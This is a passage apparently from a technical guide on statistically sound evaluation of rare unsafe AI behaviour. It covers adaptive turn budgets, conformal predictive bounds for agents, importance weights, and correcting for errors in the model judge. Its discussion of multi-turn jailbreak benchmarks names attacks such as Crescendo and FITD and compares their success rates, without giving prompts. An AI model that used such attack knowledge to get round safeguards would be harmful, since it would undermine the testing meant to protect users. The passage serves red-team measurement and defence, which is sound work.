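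The evaluator can expect about eight events in the suspicious group but has a 76% chance of seeing none in the other group. In that case the estimate will be about 1.6 per 10,000. Under the 3/n rule, the rate in the other group could still be as high as 3/5,000, which would add 5.4 per 10,000 to the total. An evaluator who needs to show that the rate is low should therefore put more of the fresh turns on prompts the search did not pick out.

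Fresh replies to a prompt that an attacker wrote during the search can show how often that prompt works. The evaluator should report this rate separately from the average, because the prompt was not in the original set. The estimate for the original prompts applies only to that set and the tested model. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) found that estimates of rare behaviour differ substantially between models and between prompt distributions.

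## Allocating the budget when tasks arrive one after another

When an evaluator monitors an AI agent in daily use, tasks arrive one at a time, and later ones may differ from earlier ones. The evaluator has to decide how many turns to spend on each task before seeing the next. Maor Lotan and colleagues designed PROBE (Predictive Bounds for Online Budget Efficiency) for this setting.

PROBE's event is a success, so T is the number of turns an agent needs to complete a task. Before the agent starts, PROBE issues an *upper predictive bound* U, a number of turns within which the agent should succeed. With a 90% target, nine in ten bounds should be correct on average. Maor Lotan and colleagues give the example of a company whose employees use coding agents. An employee sees the bound, starts the agent and may give up partway. The company can then continue some abandoned runs in an isolated copy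 of the working environment to learn whether their bounds were right. The budget covers only these extra turns. In the experiments, and in the examples below, the budget covers the whole run.

### Adjusting the bound after every error

PROBE extends adaptive conformal inference, a method that Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed for data that change over time. A model predicts the quantiles of T for each task. The evaluator keeps a working level τ and uses the predicted (1 − τ)-quantile as the bound, so at τ = 0.1 the bound is the turn by which the model expects 90% of such tasks to be finished. After each task, the evaluator updates the level:

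new τ = τ + η × (α − e),

where α is the target error rate, e is 1 if the bound was wrong and 0 if it was right, and η is the step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.005, the step size that Gibbs and Candès used, an error lowers τ by 0.0045 and a correct bound raises it by 0.0005. A lower τ means a longer bound. The level stays steady on average only if one bound in ten is wrong.

This gives a long-run guarantee without any assumption about the tasks. If τ falls below 0, the bound becomes infinite, so no error can occur and τ rises again. If τ exceeds 1, every bound is wrong and τ falls. The level therefore stays between −η and 1 + η. Its total change is η times the sum of α − e, so the errors cannot stray far from their target. After n tasks, the observed error rate is within

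(max(τ₁, 1 − τ₁) + η) / (nη)

of α, where τ₁ is the starting level. With η = 0.005 and τ₁ = 0.1, this is 18 percentage points after 1,000 tasks and 1.8 points after 10,000. A larger step tightens the guarantee and follows changes faster, but it also makes the bounds fluctuate more.

### What stopped runs hide

The update depends on whether each task's bound was wrong, but the budget is too small to check every task. Suppose the evaluator runs each task up to its bound with probability 0.3 and otherwise skips it, and 10% of the bounds are wrong. Out of 1,000 tasks, the evaluator runs about 300 and finds about 30 wrong bounds.

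If the evaluator counts every skipped task as an error, the error rate appears to be 73%. Longer bounds cannot bring it below 70%, because the skipped tasks still count as errors, so the level keeps falling until the bounds are as long as the model allows. Checking longer bounds also uses more of the budget, so the evaluator has to skip even more tasks.

If the evaluator counts every skipped task as correct, the error rate appears to be 3%. The level then rises until a third of the bounds are wrong, since 0.3 × 0.33 is about 0.1. Weighting each observed error by 1/0.3 gives the correct count of 100 errors in 1,000 tasks.

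Results from only the tasks that ran can also mislead when some tasks are more likely to run than others. In simulations from *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (2026), ordinary adaptive conformal inference kept coverage on target for the recorded outcomes, while true coverage drifted increasingly far from the target. Weighting by the known selection probabilities largely fixed this.

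### One task at a time

PROBE combines these weights with the run-or-skip design of Davidov and colleagues. For each task, it issues a bound, chooses a probability π, and then either runs the task up to the bound or skips it. It stores its caution as a number a, which is never negative, and sets

τ = τ_max × e^(−a).

The level τ therefore never exceeds τ_max or reaches zero. A larger a gives a longer bound. The starting value of a is ln(τ_max/α), which makes τ equal to α.

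Let ρ be the model's predicted probability that the bound is wrong. Let R be 1 if the task ran, and E be 1 if it ran and the bound proved wrong. PROBE then computes

s = E/π + ρ × (1 − R/π) − α,

new a = max(0, a + ηs).

The middle term is the prediction correction described earlier for adaptive runs. Its average is zero, so s equals the true error probability minus α on average, even if ρ is inaccurate.

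Suppose α = 0.1, π = 0.25, ρ = 0.12, η = 0.05 and τ_max = 0.5, so that a starts at ln 5, or 1.609. The update has three possible results:

| Outcome | s | New a | New τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped | 0.12 − 0.1 = 0.02 | 1.610 | 0.0999 |
| Ran, success within the bound | 0.12 × (1 − 4) − 0.1 = −0.46 | 1.586 | 0.1023 |
| Ran, no success within the bound | 4 − 0.36 − 0.1 = 3.54 | 1.786 | 0.0838 |

If the true error probability is 0.1, the average of s is 0.75 × 0.02 + 0.25 × (0.9 × (−0.46) + 0.1 × 3.54) = 0, and the bounds do not tend to drift. If the probability is 0.2, the average is 0.1 and the bounds lengthen.

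Here the correction reduces the variance of the error signal only from 0.39 to 0.36. Its effect is more visible on skipped tasks, where s would otherwise be −0.1 every time and the bounds would shorten steadily until an observed error lengthened them sharply.

Setting ρ equal to α would leave the bound unchanged after a skip. This is the rule that Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024) derived in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* for robots that get only occasional feedback from a person. They also tested it on Amazon stock prices, giving the method only a tenth of the true prices. Large steps produced very wide intervals, while smaller ones kept the intervals tight and the coverage on target. Step size matters more when feedback is scarce because the update divides each observed error by π, so at π = 0.1 a single error raises a by almost ten times η.

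### Choosing π from an accumulating budget

Each new task adds a fixed allowance to the budget, and any unallotted part carries over. After t tasks, the expected number of turns allotted, which is the sum of each task's π times its bound, may not exceed t times the allowance. With an allowance of 25 turns and a first bound of 80, π can be at most 25/80, or 0.31. If the evaluator sets π to 0.2, the task uses 16 of the 25 turns. A second task with a bound of 60 can then have a π of up to (50 − 16)/60, or 0.57.

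The probability also has a floor, which must be low enough to stay within budget. With an allowance of 25 turns and a floor of 0.1, the budget always covers bounds of up to 250 turns. If a bound is longer, the budget may not cover it, and PROBE would then have to stop.

PROBE picks the π that minimises the predicted coverage shortfall after the current task, within the range from the floor to the largest value the budget allows. It calculates this shortfall from the coverage guarantee, using the model's predictions in place of the unknown error probabilities. The baseline in the experiments takes the largest π the budget allows, which is the equal-cost rule from the static design except that unallotted turns carry over.

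The two rules probably make similar choices. A higher π means smaller weights and less noise, and PROBE's objective doesn't penalise the turns a run uses, so PROBE will also usually favour the largest π the budget allows. To save turns for later tasks where they would be more informative, the rule would need a penalty on turns, like the multiplier λ in the static design.

### What the guarantees are worth

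The budget guarantee limits the expected number of turns to the allowance per task, on average over the stream, but the actual total can be higher. For 1,000 tasks with an allowance of 25 turns each and no task's bound above 250, a second theorem shows that the total stays below about 31,400 turns with 95% probability, a quarter more than the planned 25,000. Maor Lotan and colleagues also describe a version with a strict limit, which runs every task up to its bound until the budget is used up. If the bounds average 110 turns, 25,000 turns last for about 230 tasks, and the method's claims do not cover the rest.

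The coverage guarantee applies to a number of tasks n that the evaluator fixes in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ, average coverage is at least

1 − α − (Γ + F − A)/n.

A is the sum of the correction terms ρ × (1 − R/π) and is zero on average. F allows for chance, and with a floor of g it is

F = √(2n × ln(1/δ)/g) + ln(1/δ)/3.

Γ limits how far the sum of the error signals s can rise above zero:

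Γ = (√(a₁² + η(2L + ηQ)) − a₁)/η,

where a₁ is the starting value of a and Q is the sum of the squared signals s². L adds up the weighted errors, each multiplied by the largest a at which the run would still have shown the bound to be wrong, plus a term for skipped tasks whose ρ is above α.

With 1,000 tasks, a floor of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, F is 245.8, which lowers the guarantee by 24.6 percentage points. A 90% target then guarantees at most about 65%, before subtracting Γ. Γ would probably lower the guarantee by another 6 points or more if every π were at the floor and the step size and starting value were those from the example.

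The appendix confirms the formula and proves a result that is stronger by 0.1 points, because the second term of F is unnecessary. The first term is large because the proof uses the largest possible weight, here 10, in place of the unknown variance. If one bound in ten were wrong, the squared weighted error would average only 1, and random variation would mask more than about 5 points of error only one time in twenty. The proof cannot assume that error rate, because the error rate is the quantity it is used to limit.

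Maor Lotan and colleagues point out that the guarantee reaches the full 90% if A cancels the other two terms. A can't cancel them in the example if the predicted error probabilities are near 0.1. Even if the evaluator skipped every task, A would reach only about 100 after 1,000 tasks, far less than F. The evaluator would need about 100,000 tasks to reduce the confidence term to 2.5 points.

### Tests on three kinds of task

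Each main experiment presented 1,000 tasks in sequence, with ten repetitions, a 90% target and an average budget of 25 turns per task. The three experiments measured different things:

- In the software engineering test, T was the number of entries in the log of a coding agent working on a GitHub issue, whether or not the agent resolved the issue.
- In the retrieval test, T was the number of documents relevant to a medical query, so no agent ran.
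- In the instruction-following test, T was the number of turns until a model's reply passed a set of automatic checks, with a second model helping it.

Only the instruction-following test therefore measured time to success.

One baseline used the model's predictions without calibration, and the other used adaptive conformal inference with weighted errors and the largest π the budget allowed. In the software and retrieval tests, the uncalibrated bounds were correct too rarely, while the weighted baseline's bounds were correct too often and were very long. PROBE's bounds were correct close to 90% of the time and were much shorter than the weighted baseline's. In the instruction-following test, PROBE's budget use stayed close to the allowed amount.

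An additional software test with a tighter budget, 15 turns per task, gives exact figures and includes a second version of the weighted baseline:

| Method | Coverage | Average bound, in turns |
|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | 81.7% | 79.8 |
| Weighted baseline, no penalty | 84.2% | 85.0 |
| Weighted baseline, penalty for skipped tasks | 97.4% | 258.2 |
| PROBE | 89.5% | 113.0 |

PROBE also came close to its 85% and 80% targets, with coverage of about 84% and 80%. At the 90% target, the budget allowed it to run only about 130 of the 1,000 tasks, so each repetition had roughly 14 errors. As a result, the average bound varied a lot between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 20 turns.

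The comparison with the weighted baseline is less convincing. The main experiments used the version with the penalty, which adds a full error for every skipped task. At the start, with a bound of about 80 turns and a budget of 15, the evaluator skips about 81% of tasks, so the apparent error rate is at least 81%. With the baseline's step size of 0.0005, τ falls from 0.1 to zero within about 280 tasks, and the bounds then stay at their longest. The penalty alone can therefore explain why this baseline's bounds were so long.

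Maor Lotan and colleagues added the penalty because the version without it covered too few tasks. They attribute the shortfall to clipping, which keeps τ between 0 and 1 and so can limit the correction after a heavily weighted error. The small step size η may be enough to explain the shortfall. In this method, the average excess error equals the total fall in τ divided by η times the number of tasks. An excess of 5.8 points over 1,000 tasks corresponds to a fall of only 0.029, so τ was still near 0.07 at the end and the bounds were still lengthening.

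PROBE's average bound varied more than ten times as much between repetitions as this baseline's, which suggests that PROBE used a larger effective step. A fairer test would tune each method's step size separately. Maor Lotan and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison does not isolate the contribution of the budget allocation.

### When the event is a failure

Maor Lotan and colleagues suggest that their approach could also predict when an agent will do something unsafe, but they tested only upper bounds. For a failure, the evaluator wants a lower bound L, a number of turns that the agent should reach without the event. The meaning of a run's outcome is then reversed:

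| | Success, upper bound U | Failure, lower bound L |
|---|---|---|
| The bound is wrong if | T > U | T < L |
| Event before the bound | Correct | Error |
| Run reaches the bound without the event | Error | Correct |
| Skipped task | Unknown | Unknown |
| Predicted quantile used | 1 − τ | τ |
| Effect of raising a | Longer bound | Shorter bound |

The formula for s stays the same, but ρ is now the predicted probability of a failure before L. The coverage proof should still hold as long as L can shrink to a single turn, since a bound of one turn is always correct.

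Tasks on which the event never happens lower the coverage of a finite upper bound and raise the coverage of a lower bound. If an agent can never complete 20% of its tasks, for example, no finite upper bound can reach 90% coverage. By contrast, a lower bound is always correct for a task on which the agent never fails.

Checking a lower bound also uses almost all its allotted turns. With a constant hazard and accurate 90% bounds, a run up to L uses 95% of its turns on average, while a run up to U uses 39% because most tasks succeed early.

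Rare failures create a further problem because they make the lower bounds very long. With the 200-turn cap from the static design, a task with a hazard of 0.00001 almost never produces an error, so the error rate falls far below the 10% target and PROBE makes its bounds less conservative. With the example's values, a falls to zero after about 330 such tasks and τ rises to 0.5. If the next task has a hazard of 0.02, PROBE predicts 35 turns without a failure, but about half of such tasks fail sooner. Average coverage stays above 99% even if one task in a hundred is this risky. The evaluator can reduce the problem by setting τ_max close to α or by keeping a separate a for tasks that look risky.

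### Average coverage and the fixed horizon

Both adaptive conformal inference and PROBE control coverage only on average over the stream. A stream has 90% coverage if its first 800 bounds are all correct and half of its last 200 are wrong. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (Liang, Ren and Chen, 2026) shows that a method can reach its target exactly while every prediction is either empty or includes all possible values. An evaluator could likewise give 90% of tasks an infinite upper bound and the rest a bound of zero, which would reach the target but provide no information about any task.

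Keeping the average very close to its target can make individual bounds worse. Even if all tasks come from the same distribution and the evaluator knows the correct bounds, the number of errors in 1,000 tasks has a standard deviation of about 9.5. A rule that keeps the running count closer than this to the expected 100 has to alter correct bounds to offset chance. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove that such a rule must make bounds worse if the permitted deviation in the error rate shrinks faster than 1/√n. If it shrinks more slowly, a suitable method can meet the limit without making bounds worse, apart from constant factors.

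Adaptive conformal inference with a constant step enforces the stricter kind of limit, so its coverage keeps fluctuating even when the tasks do not change. Steps that shrink over time let the bounds settle, but the bounds then respond slowly if the tasks change later. Liang and colleagues recalculate the threshold after each round of tasks, using that round's results. The rounds lengthen while the tasks stay the same and become short again when a test detects a change. Their method uses every outcome, so an evaluator who skips most tasks would have to add weights to the test and would detect changes later.

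PROBE's coverage guarantee also holds only for the number of tasks fixed in advance. An evaluator who checks after every 100 tasks, up to 1,000, has to divide the 5% chance of error among the ten checks, as with repeated looks at an ordinary interval. This increases the confidence term at 1,000 tasks from 24.6 to 32.7 points. Either way, the guarantee does not extend past task 1,000, and the company may have switched to a different agent by then.

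## Checking whether a reported result holds

A reader can check much of a finished evaluation without running new conversations if the evaluator has released the log of draws, the prompts, and the judge's verdicts. The final rate alone is not enough to tell whether the design was sound.

### Checking the weights

In the two-group example, the evaluator continued all 100 flagged conversations and each of the 900 others with probability 0.1. The weights of the continued conversations should add up to about 1,000, the number that started. The standard deviation of this total is 90, so a total of 1,300 would suggest that the log contains wrong probabilities. The reader should also check the total within each group that the evaluator could identify before the draw. If the log records 0.19 for every conversation, the overall total is still about 1,000, but the flagged group's weights add up to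 526 instead of 100. The evaluator then has to recover the true probabilities from the code that made the draws. If that is impossible, the evaluator can still report the events as findings but can't use the estimated rate.

Weights can be correct and still too uneven. The *effective sample size* measures this:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The four conversations in the projection example had weights of 1, 1.6, 3.08 and 20. Their effective sample size is 25.68²/413, or 1.6 out of 4. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes dashboards that show this figure beside the estimate's confidence interval, so that users can see how much the weights have reduced its precision.

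For rare events, the reader should calculate the effective sample size from only the conversations that had an event. In the two-group example, the effective sample size across all 190 continued conversations is 110 for the design that uses the flag and 190 for equal probabilities, even though the flag design's standard error is half as large. Among conversations with events, it is about 20 for the flag design and 4 for equal probabilities. The relative standard error is roughly one divided by the square root of this number, or 22% for the flag design and 50% for equal probabilities.

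Suppose 1,000 conversations produce 12 events with weight 1 and one event with weight 50. The estimated rate is 62/1,000, or 6.2%. Without the last event it would be 1.2%. The effective number of events is 1.5, so the estimate depends almost entirely on one conversation. Deleting that event would be wrong, because it also represents 49 conversations that were not run. The remedy is to run more conversations of the kind that produced it.

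A run that missed the heavy event would look much more reliable, with an effective number of 12. The reader should therefore also ask for the largest weight any conversation could have received, and calculate how far one more event with that weight would move the estimate.

Some evaluators *trim* weights, replacing any weight above a cap with the cap. Trimming reduces the variance but biases an event rate downwards. If ten conversations would have produced the event and each had a 2% chance of running, the untrimmed estimate averages ten events, with a standard deviation of about 22. Capping the weights at 10 lowers the average to two events and the typical error to about 9. The trimmed estimate is closer to the truth on average but nearly always too low, and a lower predictive bound calibrated this way will tend to be too long. An evaluator who trims should choose the cap before seeing the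 results and report the untrimmed estimate as well. Capping the run length in advance, as Davidov and colleagues do, limits the weights without this bias.

### False alarms and missed events

Suppose an event occurs in 1 of 10,000 turns, and the judge catches every event but also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 safe turns. In a million turns, the judge flags 100 real events and about 1,000 safe turns. About ten in eleven flags are false, and the reported rate is about eleven times the true rate.

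In general, if θ is the true rate, r is the share of real events that the judge flags (its *recall*) and f is the share of safe replies that it flags, the flagged rate is

p = rθ + f(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 and now common in work on model judges:

θ = (p − f)/(r − f).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval and a way to allocate human labels that makes the interval shorter. The correction works well when events are fairly common and the judge is good. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when r and f are close together.

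For rare events, the difficulty is measuring f, the rate at which the judge flags safe replies. If the judge flagged two of 2,000 replies that people labelled safe, the 95% interval for f runs from about 1 to 36 per 10,000. The flagged rate in the example is 11 per 10,000, so the corrected rate could be anything from zero to about 10 per 10,000. Measuring f with a standard error of half the true event rate would take about 400,000 labelled replies.

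Having people check every flag takes little work, since a run of 20,000 turns yields about 22 flags, of which two are real. If some flags carry large weights, people should check those first, because one false flag with weight 50 adds as much error to the estimate as 50 false flags with weight 1.

Checking flagged turns does not reveal the events a judge missed. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge of multi-turn transaction agents had a recall of about 0.2. At that recall, a flagged rate of 10% would imply a true rate of 29% to 56%, depending on how many flags are false alarms. The paper presents this range as an illustration because it measured recall by type of defect, not by turn. If a judge catches every event, finding no flags in 20,000 turns puts the upper limit on the true rate at 1.5 events per 10,000 turns. With a recall of 0.2, the limit rises to 7.5 per 10,000, and if the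 recall is unknown, no limit can be set.

People can look for missed events in a random sample of unflagged replies, but the sample has to be large. If they check 1,000 of the roughly 20,000 unflagged replies and find nothing, there could still be as many as about 60 missed events by the 3/n rule, compared with two confirmed ones. They can also give the judge replies known to contain the event and count how many it flags. This measures recall with little effort, but only for events like the ones in the test.

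Judge errors also accumulate over a conversation. At one false alarm per 1,000 turns, a conversation that never produces the event has an 18% chance of being flagged within 200 turns. The judge's errors alone would then limit a 90% predictive bound to about 106 turns. If the evaluator stops at the first flag, the evaluator also misses any real event that would have come after a false alarm. The evaluator should confirm a flag before ending the conversation.

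### When the allocation follows the judge's mistakes

An adaptive design gives more turns to prompts the judge flags, so false alarms waste budget and distort the result. In the thousand-prompt example, with the same judge and 20 turns per prompt, about three of the ten risky prompts produce a real event, while about 20 safer prompts get a false flag. If the evaluator gives 150 more turns to every flagged prompt, about 2,900 of the 3,500 extra turns go to false alarms.

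More turns will usually expose random false alarms, but not a judge that consistently misreads certain prompts. Suppose the judge wrongly flags one reply in ten on five harmless prompts about a sensitive subject and makes no other errors. Its average false-positive rate is 1 in 2,000, which looks excellent. But it flags 10% of replies to these five prompts, compared with 2% for the risky ones, so a bandit rule will keep sampling them. Weighting doesn't help, because it correctly estimates how often the judge flags replies, not how often the event occurs.

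This fault appears in the log as a few prompts accounting for most of the flags and most of the late turns. The evaluator can fix it by having a person confirm each prompt's first flag before that flag affects the allocation, which takes about 23 checks in the example. If people can't check quickly enough, the evaluator can require a second judge to agree and limit each prompt's turns until a person has checked it.

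### How reliable judges are in multi-turn tests

In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 in 15 conversations of up to ten rounds. The same three models judged every reply on a five-point scale from hard refusal to full compliance. In the conference version, Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues report that pairs of judges gave the same score in 41% to 60% of the 112 scored rounds. They contrast this with agreement above 70% in studies of ordinary instruction-following, and conclude that adversarial tests make judges unreliable.

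That conclusion is stronger than the data support for a yes-or-no event. Most disagreements between judges were over the two lowest scores, a hard refusal and a soft one, while a successful attack needed a median score of at least 4. All three judges agreed on each of the four successes, but Owiredu-Ashley notes that individual judges' scores would have changed the verdict in several other rounds. With 4 successes in 15 conversations, the 95% interval for the success rate is 8% to 55%, so the experiment provides little evidence about the models.

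The judges also saw different material in the two versions, only the current reply in one and the whole conversation in the other. A judge who sees only one reply may miss an event that becomes clear in context, so a report should state what the judges saw.

*ADVERSA* also shows that turns can fail to test anything. The attacking model refused to write an attack in 3 of the 41 rounds against Gemini, and these rounds still counted towards the limit. In earlier 30-round trials, the attacker drifted off its task after about 15 rounds and began thanking the other model for its insights. An evaluator who didn't read those messages would see the hazard fall and might attribute this to the tested model's resistance. Evaluators can avoid this mistake by also checking the attacker's messages, reporting the turns without an attack, and making no claim about turns at which most attackers had stopped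 attacking.

*MT-JailBench* compared each attack's success rate according to its own judge with the rate when three judges had to agree. These are the results against GPT-4o with the larger budget, in per cent:

| Attack | Its own judge | All three judges |
|---|---|---|
| CoA | 92.5 | 49.1 |
| XTeaming | 87.9 | 72.6 |
| FITD | 86.8 | 17.6 |
| Crescendo | 74.2 | 64.8 |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8 | 43.4 |

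FITD falls from third place to last, and Crescendo rises from fourth to second. Letting each method use its own judge therefore makes the comparison nearly useless for ranking them. The right-hand column isn't the true success rate either, because requiring all three judges to agree removes false alarms but adds missed events. If three judges each catch 80% of events and their errors are independent, all three catch the same event only 51% of the time. An attack that stops as soon as its own lenient judge reports success also has no further turns in which to satisfy the other two.

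### Using trusted labels to correct a cheap judge

An evaluator can combine a judge's verdicts on many replies with human labels on a few by using the prediction correction described for adaptive runs. The judge's verdict is the prediction, and the human label is the observed outcome. A bad judge can still make the estimate less precise than one based on the human labels alone.

Park, Zecchin and Simeone address this loss of precision in *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025). Their method, R-AutoEval+, adjusts how much it relies on the judge as evidence comes in, and falls back on the human labels if the judge proves inaccurate. Its reliability guarantee holds in finite samples. It also needs no more human labels than a method without a judge, but only when the evaluator requires a sufficiently high level of reliability. The experiments concerned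 choices such as how far to compress a model and which prompt to use, so they do not show how the method performs on rare events. Park and colleagues did not combine the method with active selection of cases to label, which they leave to future work, so the guarantee may not cover an adaptive design.

When the aim is only to show that a failure rate is below some limit, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the limit for the judge's errors. If the judge flags 80% of failures and 2% of safe replies, a 1% limit on the true failure rate becomes a limit of 0.02 + 0.78 × 0.01, or 2.78%, on the flagged rate. The evaluator then tests whether the flagged rate is below 2.78%, allowing for uncertainty in the judge's two error rates.

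All these methods require human labels from the kind of replies they correct. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports false-positive rates from 2.6% to 33.3% across prompt conditions, using another model's labels as the reference. The groups were small, but differences of this size could create a large gap in measured rates between two models with the same true rate. In one condition, the share of flags that were correct also depended on how the audit sample was drawn, at 67% in a sample of hard cases and 96% in a representative sample.

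*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a judge's error rates on one agent cannot in general be applied to another, because they depend on the transcripts the judge reads. It recommends auditing a random sample drawn with known probabilities, and reporting a range where the audit doesn't cover the cases in question. The full protocol has not yet been tested on real agents with live judges. An adaptive design needs such an audit more than most, because its long conversations are the ones that looked risky, and a judge tested on short, ordinary exchanges may perform differently on long, risky ones.

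### Which prompts a guarantee covers

A 90% predictive bound may have much lower coverage for the prompts with the longest bounds. Suppose every prompt has a hazard of 0.001, but a useless predictor gives half of them a bound of 20 turns and the other half a bound of 200:

| Bound | Chance of an event before the bound | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 20 turns | 1.9% | 98.1% |
| 200 turns | 18.1% | 81.9% |
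| All prompts | 10.0% | 90.0% |

The calibration is right on average, but a company that offers its service only for the "safest" prompts, those with a bound of 200, gets 82% coverage. The prompts with the longest bounds tend to be those on which the predictor was too optimistic, while those with the shortest bounds tend to look riskier than they are.

Davidov and colleagues warn against using their bounds in this way, and Maor Lotan and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't apply to individual tasks or subgroups. A reader can check for the problem by comparing coverage among test prompts with the shortest, middle and longest bounds. The remedy is to calibrate separately within groups fixed in advance or to run fresh conversations on the selected prompts, and both require many conversations. With 100 calibration prompts in a group and a weight of 10 for each, the standard deviation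 of the estimated miscoverage is about 10 percentage points.

The test prompts may also differ from the prompts people use. Suppose half the test prompts are medical and produce the event 4% of the time, while the rest produce it 0.2% of the time. The average rate is 2.1%, but if only 5% of real prompts are medical, the rate in use is 0.39%. The evaluator can correct for this by giving medical prompts a weight of 0.1 and the others a weight of 1.9, which reduces the effective sample size of 1,000 prompts to 552. Weighting cannot correct for types of prompts that the test left out.

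### Updates and dependence

If the provider updates the model during the run, an adaptive result can become impossible to interpret. In the design that gives every prompt five turns and then 150 more to the top 100, if the update comes between the two stages, the short and long runs test different models. The evaluator should fix the model version, or at least log it with every turn and run prompts in random order. If the model is updated, the evaluator should report results from before and after the update separately.

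Rare events happen too seldom to reveal an unannounced update to the model being tested. To detect one, the evaluator can repeat a few dozen fixed prompts each day and compare the rate of a more common behavior, such as refusal. The judge can change as well. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that reusing earlier measurements of a judge's errors assumes that the judge has stayed the same. An evaluator who stores all replies can rescore them with a single version of the judge.

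Conversations may also depend on one another, because they use variants of the same task or because the attacker learned from earlier ones. If they come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same group, n conversations are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 1,000 conversations in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, this is 270. An interval that ignores the groups is then about half as wide as it should be.

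The remedy is a *cluster bootstrap*, which recalculates the estimate many times from groups drawn at random with replacement. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied this method to a study in which GPT-5.4 judged whether different reviewers had raised similar points about a scientific paper. Each of 10,000 repetitions drew 82 papers with replacement, drew new values for the judge's two accuracy rates, and applied the Rogan–Gladen correction for judge error. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval. An evaluator of conversations could draw whole task families in the same way. If one attacker learned from every earlier conversation, all the conversations form a single group, and measuring how much the result varies requires separate runs, each with a fresh attacker.

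### Testing the whole procedure

An evaluator can test the full design on simulated conversations whose hazards they have chosen. The simulation should use the real code for the allocation, weights, stopping rule and interval, along with a simulated judge that makes mistakes. Over 1,000 simulated evaluations, the average estimate should match the true rate, spending should stay within the budget, and, if the 95% intervals are valid, between 93.6% and 96.4% of them should contain the true rate. These simulations require no calls to the tested model, so an evaluator has little reason to skip them.

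Simulations can reveal faults that are hard to see in the formulas. For example, with three expected events of equal weight, the usual 95% interval contains the true rate only about 80% of the time. This is mostly because the interval misses the true rate whenever the run produces no events or only one. The evaluator should also simulate a useless predictor, a hazard that rises late in the conversation, and hazards ten times lower than expected. A design that works only under favourable assumptions needs a higher floor or a larger budget.

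The evaluator cannot tell from simulation whether the assumed hazards resemble the real ones. To check, they can set aside part of the budget to run a small random sample of conversations to the full horizon, regardless of the replies. Forty conversations of 50 turns use 2,000 turns, a tenth of the usual budget. If the adaptive design estimated an event share of 5%, the sample should contain about two events, and five or more would occur only 5% of the time. If the true share were 20%, the sample would contain at least five events 92% of the time, but at 10% it would do so only 37% of the time. The check therefore detects large errors but usually misses an error of a factor of two. When the event is too rare to appear in the sample, the evaluator can use the same weights to estimate the share of a more common event, such as a partial refusal, and compare that estimate with the sample.

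Full runs can also test predictive bounds if the runs are long enough. In their language-model experiment, Davidov and colleagues could measure their own method's coverage directly because its bounds were all below their limit of 2,400 test replies. Two of the other methods sometimes gave bounds above that limit, so they could report only a range for those methods. If 50 of 1,000 bounds fail and 100 remain undecided when the test runs end, coverage is between 85% and 95%.

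The last test is to repeat the random draws, since a single run does not show how much the result depends on luck. An evaluator with a limited budget can divide the prompts at random into two halves and run the design separately on each. If one half gives 1.2% with a standard error of 0.4 points and the other gives 3.1% with a standard error of 0.5, the difference is about three standard errors. Either the intervals are too narrow or something changed between the runs. The evaluator should fix the random seeds in advance or publish every run, because otherwise they could try several seeds and report only the one with the fewest failures.

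### What a report should state

The entries below describe an invented evaluation of 1,000 conversations with a budget of 20,000 turns.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Aim | Estimate the share of conversations with an event, for a random sample of last month's prompts |
| Horizon | 50 turns, chosen before the run |
| Cost unit | One reply from the tested model; judge and attacker calls listed separately |
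| Allocation rule | Five turns for every conversation; then 45 more for the 100 with the highest risk scores and for 225 of the other 900, drawn at random |
| Floor | Probability of 0.25 of reaching turn 50, so the largest weight is 4 |
| Recorded probabilities | A public log of every draw, with its probability, turn, result and model version |
| Stopping rule | Each conversation ends at its first confirmed event or at turn 50; the evaluation ends when all have ended |
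| Judge error | People confirmed 14 of 31 flags and found no missed events in 1,000 random unflagged replies; the judge caught 46 of 50 known events |
| Turns spent | 19,625 allotted and 19,290 used, including 12 in which the attacker refused to attack |
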